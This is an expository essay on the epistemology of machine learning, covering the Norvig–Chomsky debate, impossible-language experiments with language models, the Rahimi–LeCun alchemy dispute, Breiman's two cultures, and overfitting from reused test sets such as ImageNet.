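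Norvig began by pointing out that statistical methods were "overwhelmingly dominant" in language technology. He had switched to them himself after about 14 years of trying to make logical rules work. He said that engineering success is evidence, but not proof, that a model has got something right about language.

Norvig also argued that most of science consists of accurate description. He looked through the then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that every article and award was more about modeling the world accurately than about providing insight, though he admitted that he might be a biased judge. One article he picked at random reported the efficiency of a new electrode for light-emitting displays. His survey misses part of Chomsky's complaint, since the electrode's makers designed an experiment and measured the result, which is quite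 different from filming leaves.

Norvig's third argument was that simple rules describe language badly. He tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English text. "I before E" alone was right 79 percent of the time, and adding "except after C" lowered this to 75 percent because of words like "science" and "species". Grammar has the same problem. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet someone has written "It quaked her bowels." A grammar that only divides sentences into correct and incorrect must either exclude this sentence or have a looser rule that also allows many bad ones. A probabilistic grammar can allow the usage but give it a low probability.

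Norvig thought Chomsky had overlooked this because he studied how people produce sentences. A speaker knows what she means, but a listener has to infer it from noisy sounds. By Bayes' rule,

p(words | sounds) ∝ p(sounds | words) × p(words).

If "ice cream" and "I scream" fit the sounds equally well, the listener has to rely on how likely each phrase is to be said, which a language model estimates.

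These are good reasons to use probabilities in a theory of language, but they do not show that an unreadable model explains language. Norvig conceded that a far more accurate table of letter sequences would give no concise insight into spelling. He wrote that such insight requires a model that represents sounds, syllables and the languages that words come from.

Breiman's division also fits only one side of this dispute. His data modelers work with probability models, and Chomsky wanted no probabilities in his grammar, although Norvig compared Chomsky's theories to a linear regression in which the analyst already knows the relation is a straight line. In 1965 Chomsky wrote that observed speech may be evidence for a linguistic theory but is not its subject.

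### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared two sentences:

(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognize the first as grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model of grammar would rule out both "on identical grounds", as equally remote from English.

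This is true of a model that gives every unseen word pair a probability of zero. Pereira (2000) used a model that also had word categories. The probability of a five-word sentence in such a model is

p(w₁) p(w₂ | w₁) p(w₃ | w₂) p(w₄ | w₃) p(w₅ | w₄),

and each conditional probability is a sum over the categories c:

p(w₂ | w₁) = Σ_c p(c | w₁) p(w₂ | c).

Suppose that 60 percent of the words after "green" are nouns and that one noun in 2,000 is "ideas". The model gives "ideas" a probability of about 0.0003 after "green", even if the two words have never appeared together. If only 2 percent of the words after "ideas" are adjectives, and one adjective in 1,000 is "green", the reverse order gets 0.00002. Nobody has to label the nouns and adjectives, because the training procedure, expectation maximization, alternates between estimating the categories and re-estimating the probabilities until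 the two are consistent.

Pereira trained his model on newspaper text. It made sentence (1) about 200,000 times more probable than sentence (2), an average factor of 11 to 12 per word over five words. To be sure the training data did not include Chomsky's famous sentence, Norvig repeated the test on books published from 1800 to 1954. He used a cruder model, which had no categories and gave unseen word pairs a small probability, and it made sentence (1) about 10,000 times more probable. He also found that every two-word part of the sentences had occurred before.

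The ratio refutes Chomsky's claim that a statistical model must treat the two sentences alike, but it does not show that being grammatical is the same as being probable. Norvig noted that both sentences are extremely improbable compared with "Effective green products sell well." A long grammatical sentence with rare words can also be less probable than a short ungrammatical one, so no probability cutoff would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

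Chomsky correctly identified another weakness in models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment," the ending of "fiddles" depends on "she". With enough repetitions of "ever", the subject falls outside the words the model uses. Norvig agreed, but pointed out that later probabilistic models, such as those that build a tree of phrases, do not have this limit.

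### The argument from impossible languages

Chomsky has a better argument than his 1957 one, and it doesn't depend on what statistical models fail to do. Linguists of his school hold that children can learn only certain kinds of language. Human grammars operate on phrases. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", for example, the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. No known language has a rule such as "put the plural marker four words after the verb", which counts words and ignores phrases. These linguists call a language with such rules *impossible*, meaning that people could not acquire it the way they acquire English.

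If a training method learns English and an impossible language equally well, its success with English can't explain why people speak languages like English rather than impossible ones. It also can't explain how children learn so quickly, if they do so by never considering impossible languages. The random-label experiment ruled out some explanations of neural networks' accuracy in the same way. More accurate predictions of English would not weaken this argument.

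In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull asserted that ChatGPT and similar programs learn languages that humans can learn and languages that humans cannot "with equal facility". Their evidence was a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which recurrent networks (an older design) learned subject-verb agreement even from partly reversed sentences.

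### Training language models on impossible languages

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the assertion on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They altered a collection of English texts in several ways and trained new models on each version, with five random seeds. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule, and others reversed all or part of each sentence. In the "hop" versions, a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came four words or four tokens (the words and word pieces that the model reads) after the verb. In the control version, the marker came immediately after the verb.

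They measured learning by *perplexity* on 10,000 test sentences:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random shuffles gave the highest perplexity, followed by shuffles with a different fixed order for each sentence length. The reversed and hop languages were much closer to their controls, but still slightly harder. In a separate test, the models predicted the verb markers less well when they had to count, but they learned the rule. Kallini and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 learns real languages more easily, probably because it is better at predicting words from others nearby.

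Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read the same results as support for Chomsky. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a different order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once, so any learner would find these hard. The informative cases are the impossible languages with simple rules, and GPT-2 learned several of those almost as easily as English.

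This objection seems right about the shuffles. The hop languages are a fairer test, but the linguist Tim Hunter raised another problem with them in 2025. Both the control rule and the hop rule place the marker at a fixed distance from the verb, so neither refers to phrases. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 learns rules more easily when the distance is short, but not whether it learns rules about phrases more easily than rules about counting.

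Tests on more languages gave conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and on shuffled or reversed versions of each. In 11, the real language had lower perplexity than all its altered versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighboring words made no significant difference. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three, so no single perplexity threshold separates possible languages from impossible ones.

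In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) made 54 comparisons between real and altered versions of nine languages. The real language was easier to learn in only 28, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Seven of the nine languages were no harder to learn when whole sentences were reversed. However, the count of 28 gives negligible and large differences the same weight, and some of the alterations were small, such as swapping the first and third words. Ziv and colleagues also acknowledge that their different training settings could have changed the results, but reply that the method shouldn't be that fragile if it is to tell us anything about human learning.

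Results for reversed English alone differ widely. With a single training run for each language, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.83 for GPT-2 on natural language and 1.81 on the reversed version, which implies a perplexity about 2.7 times as high. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, found a difference of only 1 percent for GPT-2 on fully reversed English.

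Jia and colleagues also tested larger models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows each model's number of parameters and the percentage by which its perplexity was higher on each altered language than on that language's control.

| Altered language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 88.2 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
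| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3 | 39.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Reversed after a marker | 9.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9 | 14.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The difference nearly disappears for the last two languages in the largest model. Jia and colleagues attribute this to size and conclude that large models come close to what Chomsky claimed. However, the smallest Qwen model, with half as many parameters as the Llama model, handled the late verb markers much better, so size can't be the whole explanation.

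A bigger difficulty is that the Llama and Qwen models had first trained on 9 to 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text. They could already model English, so they only had to learn how the researchers had altered it. An adult who reads English can learn to read it backward, but that doesn't show that a child could learn backward English as a first language. A fair test would be to train a large model only on the impossible language, as Kallini and colleagues did with a small one.

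The evidence about people is also limited. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's coauthors, point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that adults in a 2003 study learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Chomsky's supporters cite the same study because the two versions engaged different regions of the brain. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that another standard source, from 1993, concerns a single person. It would be unethical to raise children on an impossible language to test whether they could learn it.

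The experiments are evidence against the claim that language models learn everything equally well. They are much weaker evidence that a language is hard for the models for the same reasons it would be hard for a child.

### What each side wanted to understand

Chomsky and Norvig both wanted to understand nature, but Chomsky meant the human capacity to acquire language, while Norvig meant language as people use it. Norvig treated the fitted model as evidence about that use. He agreed that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them, and suggested studying where a model succeeds, where it fails, and how it improves with more data. The impossible-language experiments study models this way, although they mainly reveal properties of the training method, particularly which languages it learns easily.

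Applying these results to people requires a further assumption about which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the mind. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, suggest one that researchers could test. Unlike people, a language model has in effect perfect memory for a long stretch of text. If limiting that memory made impossible languages harder for the model to learn, that would be some evidence that human memory limits help determine which languages exist. Chomsky admired bee scientists for doing this kind of experiment on bees.

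Language models learn a great deal of grammar without built-in rules specific to language, which weakens the claim that nothing could learn a grammar from examples without such rules. But they typically need many orders of magnitude more text than a child hears. Their success therefore does not settle Chomsky's question, a large part of which is how children learn grammar from so little.

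## The 2017 alchemy dispute compared with 2001

Chomsky criticized statistical models of language as an outsider, but in December 2017 a machine learning researcher, Ali Rahimi of Google, complained about missing explanations in his own field. He was speaking at NIPS, the conference for which Breiman had refereed papers in 1995, to accept the Test of Time award, which honors a paper from about ten years earlier. He and Benjamin Recht had won it for a way of speeding up support vector machines and related methods by giving a linear model random functions of the inputs. In the speech, which the two wrote together, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy.

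According to Synced's news report *LeCun vs Rahimi*, Rahimi credited the alchemists with discovering medicines and ways of making glass, just as machine learning had produced programs that recognize voices and win at Go. But the alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi was worried because machine learning was spreading to health care and public debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge."

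### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had done much to develop neural networks for images, answered the next day in a Facebook post, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong. He mainly argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He thought theorists naturally choose simple phenomena and take up a complex one only after it has become useful.

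LeCun also argued that demanding theory first had already done damage. Training a neural network can stop at any of many minima, so nobody could prove that it would find the lowest. He wrote that researchers for this reason abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though the networks worked, and turned to methods with guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight after dropping them somewhere else. The methods he mocked included "1957-style random feature methods", apparently a dig at the prize-winning paper.

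The list of inventions shows that theory can come later, but not that a field loses anything by asking for it. LeCun's account of the lost decade is also open to dispute. Hinton, who also backed neural networks in those years, blamed slow computers and small data sets. Breiman wrote in 2001 that support vector machines had proved more accurate than neural networks, so even researchers who cared only about test error had a reason to switch. Support vector machines grew out of Vapnik's theory, so they are an exception to LeCun's rule that invention comes before theory.

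LeCun supported theoretical work. He was helping to organize a workshop at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles to interest mathematicians in deep learning, and he told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining that others didn't.

### Rigor as better experiments

Rahimi replied within hours that he wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems." LeCun agreed that simple theorems would be good, but doubted there would be any specific to neural networks. He pointed out that physicists also have no general formula for the motion of three bodies that attract one another.

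Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, later explained that by rigor they mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories." They objected to experiments that only try to beat a benchmark, and asked for controlled experiments like the ones physicists run. They thought "because it worked" should be the justification of last resort, but they did not want the field to slow down.

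Several of their examples concerned gradient descent. In one, a change in the rounding of numbers had ruined a training run that used Adam, a popular version of the method. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient g,

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²,

and divides it by 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct for starting at zero. The usual β₂ is 0.999. The new procedure rounded it to 1, so the divisor became zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was a software bug and showed nothing about the algorithm.

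Computers round each intermediate sum, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. In one case, changing only that order led gradient descent to a very different solution. Breiman had seen similar instability in his 100 runs of a small network. He concluded that people should interpret any one model with care, while Rahimi and Recht concluded that engineers did not understand their main tool.

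They also hypothesized that faster training methods sometimes give worse test results because engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, and so end up with designs that suit gradient descent. If this is right, some of the evidence that gradient descent has a helpful bias of its own may instead be evidence about the choice of networks. An experimenter could investigate this by designing networks around a faster method from the start and comparing the errors on new cases.

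In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues made more specific proposals. *Google AI Expert*, a news article, reports that they recommended removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked, and running basic sanity tests on its results. Bownds (2018), a blog post with further news coverage, adds that Rahimi wanted researchers to break performance down in detail, to see whether an improvement in one area made another worse. The post also quotes François Chollet, another Google researcher, who complained that people adopt pet ways of setting the learning rate, the size of each correction in training, without knowing why one is better than another.

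If two parts of an algorithm can substitute for each other, removing one part at a time will make both look useless. Breiman had noticed the same problem when deleting correlated variables. Experimenters therefore need to remove combinations of parts too, and an algorithm with ten parts has 1,023 possible sets to remove.

### The arguments side by side

| Argument | 2001 | 2017–2018 | How well they match |
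|---|---|---|---|
| Results can come before explanations | Breiman: seek accuracy first, then try to understand why | LeCun: the steam engine came before thermodynamics | Closely |
| Demanding an explanation first excludes good methods | Breiman: insisting on data models kept statisticians out of speech and image recognition | LeCun: insisting on guarantees led researchers to drop neural networks | Closely, though the demands differed |
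| Trial and error is not enough | Efron: experiments without theory follow fashion | Rahimi and Recht: "trying things until they work" is poor empiricism | Partly, since Efron stressed theory and they stressed experiments |
| The stakes are high | Breiman: unreliable data models may guide policy | Rahimi: poorly understood systems may govern health care | Same worry about opposite practices |
| Statisticians should model the process behind the data | Cox: usually yes; Breiman: often no | Not in dispute | No counterpart |

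LeCun and Breiman both thought that showing a method works could come before explaining it in theory. When Efron questioned the new methods, Breiman answered, "Prove that you've got a better mousetrap and I'll buy it." But Breiman was resisting colleagues who wanted a probability model of the data, while the researchers LeCun criticized wanted a proof that training would succeed.

Breiman also used the history of physics, but to argue to Efron that science moves from simple to complex models. He wrote that general relativity is harder to understand than Newton's equations, and that physicists accept this and extract what information they can. This is a weak defense of black boxes, because the terms in Einstein's equations stand for identifiable things such as energy and the curvature of space, and nobody can say the same about the weights of a large network. LeCun's steam engine is a better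 comparison, because people built and used steam engines before they could explain them well.

### Efron's two rules

Efron's 2001 warning about experiments without theory consisted of two rules. The first was that new methods always look better than old ones. He wrote that this happens because it is easy to cheat without meaning to, by choosing favorable examples or by working harder on the "exciting new challenger" than on the "dull old standard." The second was that complicated methods are harder to criticize than simple ones. By then it was easy to check the efficiency of a logistic regression, but finding the limits of a support vector machine took a great deal of work.

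The FICO credit data illustrate the first rule. Logistic regression and XGBoost were practically tied when the inputs were cut into ranges for both. A researcher who prepared the inputs for only one model would have reported that model ahead, by 3.3 points for XGBoost or 2.2 points for logistic regression.

Breiman's mousetrap remark does not address Efron's point that an apparently convincing demonstration can come from unequal effort on the methods being compared. Breiman's best comparison had this weakness. His random forest ranked first on all four data sets from an earlier project, whose best classifier had an average rank of 7.3, but he ran the forest himself after the other results had been published. Extra care probably doesn't explain such a large gap, especially since he reported that forests need little adjustment.

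Rahimi and his colleagues had a similar concern. Removing parts of a new algorithm can show that its advantage came from better settings rather than the new idea. A fair comparison also has to tune the old method, because removing parts of the new one cannot show whether the old one would have done as well with equal tuning.

Efron had a different remedy. He thought clarifying the reasoning behind a new method was one of the best things statisticians do, citing a mathematical analysis of boosting by Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. Rahimi and Recht would presumably have welcomed such work, but they thought a good experiment could be rigorous without it.

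### Where the comparison breaks down

The central question in 2001 was whether statisticians should model the process behind the data. Neither side raised that question in 2017, and nobody argued for such models as Cox had. Both sides accepted prediction as the goal and neural networks as the means, but they disagreed over how well researchers needed to understand the training method.

Breiman could have taken either side in 2017. He advised seeking accuracy first, which supports LeCun, but he also wanted a theory that would explain boosting. In 1995, he defined theory as a mathematical framework, theorems and proofs, and asked for less of it and more inquiry. This is very close to the addendum's position that experiment is the most important part of rigor. These statements are compatible, because a researcher can use a method before understanding it and still regard the lack of understanding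 as a problem to work on.

Breiman's position within his field was more like Rahimi's than LeCun's, because he and Rahimi both attacked the majority view while LeCun defended it. The majority Breiman attacked in 2001 had plenty of theory and, he thought, too few useful results, while the one Rahimi attacked had impressive results and little theory. Both critics accused their colleagues of accepting a routine justification too easily, which was a standard data model in Breiman's case and a good benchmark score in Rahimi's.

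Synced confused the training method with the fitted model. It described Rahimi as worried that researchers cannot tell why a model gives a particular output, and ended its report by asking whether people want effective models or simpler, transparent ones. That choice is Breiman's Occam dilemma, which Rahimi and Recht do not pose in their addendum. They mention interpretability only as a separate and equally important line of work.

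Yiran Chen of Duke University thought the two sides hardly contradicted each other, since one wanted better explanations and the other said methods can work without them. This is mostly right, but the two sides still disagreed about standards. LeCun treated inventing new tricks as an important goal in itself. Rahimi and Recht thought a researcher who presents a trick should try harder to find out why it works.

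### Influence or resemblance

These similarities do not show that the 2001 exchange influenced the one in 2017, though the two have some institutions in common. Breiman attended NIPS from 1992 and in his article pointed statisticians to its proceedings. Recht taught at Berkeley, as Breiman had, but arrived years after Breiman died in 2005. The hand-designed digit network in Breiman's article apparently came from AT&T Bell Labs, where LeCun worked on the same kind of problem.

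Neither LeCun's post nor the addendum mentions Breiman. This is only weak evidence that he did not influence the dispute, because both texts are short and informal, and Recht has since written a great deal, including books and a newsletter.

Both sides also had reasons of their own. LeCun was recalling a period when his methods were out of favor. Recht had helped run the random-label experiment a year earlier. That experiment bears on one of Breiman's 1995 questions, but many researchers were asking that question by then. The simplest explanation for the similar arguments in 2001 and 2017 is that both times people had methods that worked better than anyone could explain.

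### Statisticians look back

By 2021 statisticians generally agreed that Breiman had been right to promote algorithmic methods, but few thought he had settled the argument. Mentch and Hooker called "Breiman won" a simplistic summary, and Efron had written a year earlier that the story had no clear winners or losers.

In *The Two Cultures* (2021), Robert Kass, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, was more critical. He considered Breiman's warnings important and timely and agreed that statisticians were often too timid, but he largely sided with Cox and Efron. He wrote that prediction had "not cured the wishful analysis disease." He thought people outside the field now expected great results from sprinkling "machine learning dust" on a problem, and that they abused these methods as badly as others had abused linear regression.

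Kass offers this as a judgment from experience and does not count cases. It is plausible because a test set checks only whether a model predicts similar cases well, not whether an analyst has read too much into a list of important variables. Kass also considers it "staggeringly strange" to assume, in most scientific work, that the test data are equivalent to the new data that matter. Scientists trust a finding more when it holds up in different laboratories, with different equipment, or in different species.

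Kass also thought Breiman had held data models to an impossible standard by treating them as claims about the mechanism that produced the data. Kass's alternative is to use an imperfect model and look for where it fails. His example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, essays written in support of the US Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace modeled how often each man used 165 selected words, estimated the rates from papers of known authorship, and concluded that Madison had written all 12. The evidence was decisive for ten and strong for the other two.

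They then looked for possible errors by checking whether a few words had too much influence, whether correlations between words mattered, and whether simpler methods gave the same answer. Rahimi's proposal to remove the parts of an algorithm one at a time has a similar purpose. This kind of checking is not specific to either of Breiman's cultures, and analysts in both can neglect it.

Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"*, were warmer toward Breiman. They called the success of deep learning perhaps the culmination of what he had advocated. (They also said that nobody used neural networks for predictive accuracy when he wrote, which was mistaken, since he had watched speakers report test results for neural networks in 1992.) But they argued that prediction was no longer enough, and that researchers could not go on ignoring questions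 of "why" and "if", meaning whether a phenomenon exists, why an analysis found it, and whether it would survive a change in the data.

They supported this with a simulation in which random forests helped to estimate the average effect of a treatment. The standard estimate is the average over people of

μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + [(D − π̂(X)) / (π̂(X)(1 − π̂(X)))] × (Y − μ̂_D(X)).

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ predict a person's outcome Y with and without the treatment, π̂ predicts the chance of receiving it, and D is 1 for people who did and 0 for the rest. The first two terms give the predicted effect, and the last term corrects it using the errors in the predictions. In large samples the estimate is right if either the outcome predictions or the treatment predictions are right. If both are somewhat wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of their errors.

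A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. With two input variables, the share of the forests' intervals that contained it rose from 83.5 percent with 1,000 people to 94 percent with 6,000. With 20 inputs, the share fell from 56.6 percent to 32.5 percent. More data can lower the share because the intervals narrow faster than the forests' errors shrink. For example, if an estimate is off by 0.15 and the margin of error is 0.20, the interval includes the true effect. With six times as many people, the margin falls to about 0.08, so the interval misses the true effect if the estimate is still off by 0.15.

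In another setting, with 200 inputs, the share fell from 18.5 percent to 0.1 percent. That result needs checking, because the printed formulas imply an average effect of zero if two of the inputs have the same average, but Bradic and Zhu measure the error as if the average effect were one. In the setting with 20 inputs, the formula seems to make many people almost certain to get the treatment or almost certain not to, which makes the effect hard to estimate by any method. The simulation still shows that a method known for accurate predictions can give a wrong answer about a treatment with growing confidence. Bradic and Zhu wrote that they did not know why the forests failed.

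They could detect the failure only because they had written the formulas that generated the data and so knew the right answer. Kass points out that such simulations depend on statistical models. A researcher who follows Rahimi and Recht's advice and runs a simple, controlled experiment on an algorithm will therefore often start by assuming that a stated model generated the data, as Breiman's opponents did. The assumption is safer in an experiment because the researcher can generate the data from that model.

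## Reused test sets: from credit scoring to ImageNet and coding benchmarks

An analyst with real data can't check a model against a known truth, as Bradic and Zhu could in their simulation, and has to rely on a test set. Breiman listed this as one of the lessons of his consulting years: "predictive accuracy on test sets is the criterion for how good the model is." Bruce Hoadley, the commentator from the credit-scoring business, mostly agreed but pointed out a weakness in the criterion, which becomes more serious when many people compete on the same test set.

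Hoadley wrote in his comment on Breiman that every algorithmic method has settings that someone must choose, such as how heavily to penalize large weights. Analysts learn which settings give excellent test results, and "there is sometimes a little tinkering, which involves peeking at the test sample." The reported error is then too low. Hoadley compared this to the tinkering that spoils goodness-of-fit tests, one of Breiman's own complaints about data modelers. He asked how anyone could optimize a model and still get an unbiased estimate of its generalization error. In his rejoinder, Breiman responded to Hoadley's points about changing conditions and interpretability but did not answer this question.

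### Choosing the luckiest model

Suppose 100 models are each right 80 percent of the time, and an analyst tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. By luck, one might get 787 cases right and another 815. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the analyst keeps the model with the highest score, its score will average 83.1 percent, but it will still be right only 80 percent of the time on new cases. The table gives the average winning score in percent when the models make their mistakes independently.

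| Equal models tried | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 81.9 | 80.6 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 81.3 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks as the test set gets larger. Real models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance, which reduces the inflation.

Significance tests have the same problem. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a paradox named after David Freedman, a statistician whose critiques of regression Breiman admired. An analyst looks through many inputs, keeps the ones that seem related to the outcome, fits a linear regression to those, and runs a standard test. The result can look highly significant even if every input is random noise, because the test doesn't account for the inputs the analyst discarded.

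A competitor who uses each score to plan the next submission can do more damage. For example, someone who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will get about 55 percent right. But if she reverses the answers in every set that scored below half, then takes a majority vote of all the sets on each question, she will get about 79 percent right. This works because each score gives her a little information about the answers to this test, but she would still be guessing on any other question.

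In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed defending public competitions with a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, so most of the random submissions would reveal nothing. The competition company Kaggle has a simpler defense, which is to split the test set in two, show scores on one part during the contest, and use the other for the final ranking.

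### The common task framework

Competitions like these are central to machine learning. The linguist Mark Liberman calls the arrangement the *common task framework*. Organizers publish training data, competitors use it to build prediction rules, and a referee automatically scores the rules on test data the competitors can't see.

In Liberman's account, the framework grew out of a crisis in machine translation. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research and judged it prone to "glamor and deceit". He thought researchers were too impressed by theories such as Chomsky's and gave too little attention to how well their programs translated. Funding almost disappeared for decades. Then a speech and language group at IBM began to make measurable progress with Canadian government documents in both English and French. By the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency,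 had adopted the framework for translation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared the hidden data and scored the results. DARPA later used the framework for recognizing speakers, fingerprints and printed text.

In 2017 the Stanford statistician David Donoho argued that this framework was the prediction culture's chief strength, and that Breiman's article had not made this clear. A neutral referee and a single score let many people work on the same problem and see immediately whether a small change helped. Liberman had observed that error rates in such contests fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through small improvements. Donoho claimed that the fields where machine learning had succeeded were essentially those that had used the framework systematically.

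Breiman praised machine learning researchers for publishing accuracy estimates that allow comparisons, and he discussed a 1992 NIST contest in reading handwritten digits. But he did not present the contest as a reason for the field's progress.

Donoho's claim is plausible but hard to separate from another explanation. Organizers can run such a contest only where data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers, and those conditions also make a problem easier for machine learning. A winning program also may not be useful in practice. Donoho himself noted that Netflix never used the program that won its million-dollar contest for predicting what its customers would like. Hoadley had a similar worry in 2001. A bank with enough staff to investigate only 0.5 percent of its transactions wants to know how much fraud losses will fall, and the model with the lowest error rate may not save the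 most money.

The framework has nevertheless become what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase borrowed from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Under this rule, researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best previous score on a *benchmark*, a shared task with fixed test data and a fixed scoring method. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* lists the standard complaints about this practice, including that researchers will eventually overfit to the benchmark.

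### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Benjamin Recht, of the alchemy speech, and three colleagues at Berkeley tested that complaint directly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had been the main benchmarks in image recognition for almost ten years, and researchers commonly tuned their networks on the same pictures they used to report accuracy. Recht's team made new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as exactly as they could.

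For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection, matched the original mix of search words, and had two graduate students follow the original labeling instructions. For ImageNet they took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object, which gave them 10,000 pictures. They tested old and new models on both versions of each test set. The table shows some of the results, in percent correct.

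| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear model on random features | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5 | 44.0 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures. On ImageNet the loss amounted to about five years of progress. It looked like overfitting on a grand scale, but Recht and colleagues argued that it was not. They divided the change in a model's error into three parts:

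L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

Here L_S and L_S′ are the model's error rates on the old and new test pictures, and L_D and L_D′ are its error rates on unlimited supplies of pictures of the old and new kinds. The first difference on the right comes from tuning to the old test set. The second comes from a small distribution shift, which arises if the new pictures are harder on average. The third is sampling error, which is only about one percentage point for 10,000 pictures.

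A single model's results can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of harder pictures, but comparing many models can help. Later networks lost less accuracy on the new test set than earlier ones did. If the extra years of tuning on the old test set had made their gains partly false, they should have lost more. Each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet test went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one, or 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

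The figure of 1.7 exaggerates the case somewhat. A model that is nearly perfect on the old pictures will lose fewer points on harder ones than a weaker model will, so a slope above 1 is to be expected. A fairer comparison puts each accuracy on a bell-curve scale, where 50 percent is 0, 84 percent is 1 and about 98 percent is 2. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues sketch, an equally varied but harder test moves every network down this scale by the same distance. For the seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary of results, the distance is between 0.42 and 0.47, with 0.45 for both the best and the worst. This gives no sign that the later models had overfitted more.

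They also showed how much accuracy depends on the choice of pictures, even among correctly labeled pictures from the same source. For each ImageNet picture they recorded the *selection frequency*, the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class. The new test set in the table had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the 0.71 they measured for the original. When they chose pictures with an average of 0.85 instead, accuracy was only 3 points below its original level, and with an average of 0.93 it was 2 points above it.

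*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later accounted for most of the drop. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so its selection frequency depended partly on chance. Flickr searches return many poor pictures, and some of these got a high frequency by chance and entered the new test set. The new pictures were therefore harder than their measured frequencies suggested. Trusting the score of the luckiest model is the same error. After new measurements and a correction, only about 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

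Overfitting through reuse could still account for part of the remainder. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison would miss a loss that was the same for every model. But the years of progress on these two benchmarks were real. They suggested two possible reasons why reuse had not done more harm. The networks that researchers produce may be too similar for any of them to score much higher than the others by chance, and the field may behave like Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, since people mostly build on clear improvements.

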